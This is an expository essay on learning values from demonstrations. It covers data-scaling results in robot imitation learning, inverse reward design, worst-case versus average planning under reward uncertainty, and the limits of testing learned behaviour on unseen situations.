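Language models wrote many of the demonstrations in the experiments on teaching values. People write them more slowly, and they may be unable to provide any for some of the decisions that matter most to alignment. Doctors and judges who handle hard cases well have little time to record thousands of them. Emergencies such as an attack on a power grid are rare, and staging one for practice is expensive or dangerous. If AI systems take on work that people can't do, people won't be able to demonstrate it, although they may still be able to judge the results.

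### Too few examples, or none of the right kind

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is made in an emergency, and an engineer records decisions at random. A thousand recordings have about a 10% chance of including at least one emergency, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance. This engineer has too few examples, so collecting more would help.

If the people in the recordings always passed emergencies to a supervisor off camera, the engineer would never record one, however long the recording continued. The recordings of the corridor with the red door have the same kind of gap. A good assumption can make up for a small number of examples, but when a whole kind of example is missing, there is no way to tell from the demonstrations whether the assumption is true.

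### Spending the budget on variety

People who can record only a limited number of demonstrations can still choose where to record them. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much this choice matters for behaviour cloning, using over 40,000 demonstrations collected with hand-held grippers. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a bottle, tip it over a mug and set it on a coaster. In another, it had to put a computer mouse on its pad, facing forwards. The researchers recorded each task in up to 32 places, with a different object in each, and tested the policies in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each stage of the task without knowing which policy was in control.

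The table arranges the scores by the total number of demonstrations. A perfect score is 1.

| Places | Pouring, about 220 demonstrations | Pouring, about 900 | Mouse, about 220 | Mouse, about 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | – | 0.15 | – |
| 4 | 0.59 | – | 0.38 | – |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

With about 220 demonstrations, spreading them over eight places instead of two raised both scores by about half a point. Recording four times as many demonstrations in the same eight places brought no further gain. Both scores fell when the researchers spread 220 demonstrations over 32 places, about seven in each. Each score comes from a single trained policy, so the small differences may be noise.

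The benefit of extra demonstrations levelled off at about 50 per place. When the researchers used all their recordings, the gap to a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − score ≈ β · M^α,

where M is the number of places. The published scores give an α of about −0.58 for pouring and −0.68 for the mouse, so each doubling of the number of places cut the gap by a third or slightly more. The researchers predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 places.

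They then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people gathered the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places. Averages like these can hide poor results in particular places. For example, pouring succeeded in 85% of trials overall, but in only 40% at one of the eight test places. The researchers also tested only in new places, so their scores don't show whether variety narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar places or improved the policies everywhere.

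Controlled studies of this kind are still rare, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), and the later ones only partly agree. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a robot model on each of three equally large samples of one dataset. The first sample drew on every task, the second on the 10% of tasks most relevant to the tests, and the third on 10% of the scenes. After the same further training, the average scores were 0.46, 0.36 and 0.33, respectively. When the objects and surroundings were new, restricting the scenes hurt performance more than restricting the tasks.

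Variety among the demonstrators made learning harder. People performed the same movement at different speeds, and when Shi and colleagues evened out the speeds, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. Differences in speed are mostly noise. But a machine that is learning values has to learn how people differ about what is right, so evening out those differences could do harm.

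*HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a study in which robots generally did better in unseen homes as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, with the number of samples fixed. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), success in unseen rooms rose from 44% to 57% when the number of training rooms increased from two to eight. This is weaker evidence that variety helps, because the number of demonstrations also quadrupled.

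*MolmoB0T* (2026) is evidence against the general rule. With 50,000 simulated demonstrations of picking up objects, adding environments helped little, but adding demonstrations from the same 5,000 environments did help. The researchers suggest that the pretrained vision system could already handle unfamiliar backgrounds. Each simulated environment also had several rooms, so even the smallest set of environments may have been varied enough.

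Some tasks also need many demonstrations even when the demonstrations are varied. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots on tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole. The number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate grew faster than exponentially as the clearance shrank towards a limit.

An engineer with a fixed budget for demonstrations has to decide what to vary in them. The method in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) requires the engineer to list the factors, such as lighting or table texture. It then predicts how much a policy would gain from more demonstrations that vary each factor, and divides the budget accordingly.

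This matters more for values than for pouring, where the goal was the same everywhere and variety mainly taught the robots to cope with new rooms and bottles. Recordings from two corridors with the red door at opposite ends would reveal more about the goal than recordings from 32 corridors with the door always on the right. Villin and colleagues actively choose environments to find contrasts like this. Adding reasons to the demonstrations may provide some of the same information.

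### Acting while the goal is uncertain

A machine may have to act before anyone can demonstrate what to do. One option is to keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose an action by taking all of them into account.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer forgets about lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that

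P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β · V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward leads to in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. No training map contained lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains the designer's choice as well as one that doesn't. The robot keeps both and plans for the worst case.

The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. In one version of the method, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats this behaviour as β demonstrations from the designer, and runs ordinary IRL. In simulated grids, robots using the method avoided lava far better than robots that took the reward literally, even when no feature identified lava. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into a familiar type, because some of the lava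 then looked like the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss out on good things, such as a pot of gold. Suppose somebody has put a rug on the shortest way to the red door, and none of the demonstrations included a rug. The robot assigns a 90% probability to rewards under which people don't mind it crossing the rug, and 10% to rewards under which they mind a lot.

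| Route | Score if people don't mind | Score if they mind | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 10 | −10 | 8 | −10 |
| Round the rug | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A robot that maximises average reward crosses the rug, while one that plans for the worst case goes around it. The cautious robot scores 5 points less per trip if people don't mind the rug being crossed, and 15 points more if they do. Asking somebody about the rug would let the robot choose the better route in either case, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their method.

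Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose a point between the two extremes. Their method maximises

λ · (average score) + (1 − λ) · (average score in the worst cases),

where the worst cases are a fixed share of the probability, such as the worst 10%. With that share, crossing the rug scores 8λ − 10(1 − λ), which is more than 5 only if λ is above about 0.83.

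Brown and colleagues give the example of a factory deciding when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Leaving a part alone is probably cheap but could be very expensive. A policy that maximises the average outcome never replaces anything. The most cautious policy sometimes replaces parts in ageing machines and always replaces them in the oldest. Policies in between greatly reduce the worst losses while lowering the average only slightly. Brown and colleagues warn that ignoring the average completely can lead to absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy road. They also say that their method does not guarantee safety.

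A less obvious difficulty with planning for the worst case is that the choice of plan depends on what we score as zero. Suppose we score each route by how much better it is than crossing the rug. Going round now scores −5 if people don't mind and +15 if they do, while crossing always scores 0. The worst case for going round is −5, so the cautious robot crosses the rug, although nobody's wishes have changed. On average, crossing still scores 3 points higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem and got the best results by comparing each plan with typical behaviour in training.

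Averages avoid that difficulty but depend on the probabilities. The 10% in the example comes entirely from the prior, since no demonstration involved rugs. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for a prior that adds as little information as possible. A common choice gives equal weight to every reward with values between −1 and 1. They prove that this prior can favour some policies over others before the learner has seen any demonstrations, and they construct priors that don't.

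Under such a prior, the robot can plan with a single reward, the centroid, which is the average of all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Planning with the centroid gives the best average result because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. If the expert always acts optimally, the centroid gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to any other action in the states the expert visits. In all other states, it gives every action the same score.

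This takes few demonstrations. If the expert visits 20 states, and each has at least a 10% chance of appearing in any one demonstration, 60 demonstrations are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% probability. Planning with the centroid is then optimal in the original environment. But in the three-cell corridor with swapped buttons, the robot would earn a point at every step by pressing "right" against the wall, which is also what a cloned policy would do. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, where the arrow buttons moved the agent in the opposite direction from before, the robot also tended to repeat the expert's actions.

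Averaging over all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations is therefore not enough to make an inferred reward transfer to a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli also note that a prior that is neutral in the original environment may not be neutral in the new one.

### Looking for the failure in advance

Leaving a whole kind of situation out of training gives a more useful test than holding back demonstrations at random, which tests the learner only on familiar kinds. For values, an engineer could sort recorded decisions into groups, such as emergencies, disputes between two people and requests to keep a secret, then train on all the groups but one and test on the one left out. Repeating this for each group shows which groups the learner can handle without training on examples from them.

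The test should also measure what the machine does, because a policy can predict people's actions well and still act poorly. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a pouring policy trained by adjusting only a small number of weights in its vision system predicted human actions with an error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0060 for a fully trained policy. But it scored only 0.72 when controlling the robot, while the fully trained policy scored 0.90.

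Testing at several sample sizes gives two learning curves for each method, one for familiar situations and one for held-out situations. Researchers can use these curves to compare methods at equal in-distribution performance and to see where extra demonstrations stop improving the held-out score. In the robot study, policies trained in 16 places scored 0.48 at pouring with 64 demonstrations and 0.76 with 200. The score then stayed between 0.73 and 0.80 up to 6,400 demonstrations. When the held-out curve flattens like this, more recordings from the same places are unlikely to help. If the curve for familiar situations is still rising, testing only those situations would make more recordings look useful.

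Engineers can also change the prior and see whether the behaviour changes. In the rug example, the robot that maximises the average stops crossing once the probability that people mind exceeds 25%. If two reasonable priors fall on either side of 25%, the robot's choice comes from the prior, not from anything it learned from people. With neural networks, engineers can change the random seed, as D'Amour and colleagues did, or start from a different pretrained model.

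This test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. When equally accurate copies disagree about a situation, the demonstrations don't settle what to do, and a person should decide. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies may share a false assumption.

If a machine passes all n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Passing a thousand tests shows at that confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests. These limits apply only to situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. We also can't test a machine on a kind of situation nobody has thought of, or score its decision when we don't know what the right decision was.

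### Whether any finite set of tests is enough

A sceptic could argue that the cases that matter most for alignment fall into this gap. For any finite set of tests, there is a reward function that matches the true one on all of them and differs elsewhere. If no test includes lava, for example, that function might assign a high value to driving into it. Adding lava to the tests rules out that function but leaves others that differ from the true one over something else. Collecting more varied demonstrations has the same limit, since they also cover a finite number of situations.

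The argument is weaker if people's values have some structure. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of ten known features. Demonstrations that determine the ten weights then determine the reward in every situation those features describe, including untested ones. Similarly, the pouring robots worked in rooms they had never seen because those rooms differed from old ones in familiar ways. But determining the reward this way requires a complete list of features, and a new situation may be grave because of something nobody listed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one.

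A machine may also not need the right answer in every case if it can detect when it doesn't have one. It could then stop, ask or take the option that is least bad under all the rewards it considers possible. This works for a robot that comes across lava, because standing still is safe, but it works less well for a system defending a power grid, where doing nothing could be the worst choice and there may be no time to ask.

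Tests can rule out bad methods even if they can't prove a method is safe. A learner that fails on an unfamiliar but ordinary kind of decision is a poor candidate for handling stranger ones. Developers can also give a machine responsibility in stages, collect demonstrations of the new situations each stage brings, and test again before the next. DAgger similarly collects demonstrations for the states a robot drifts into. Giving responsibility in stages relies on early mistakes being minor enough to learn from. Where the first mistake could be irreversible, developers would also have to limit what the machine can do without a person's approval.
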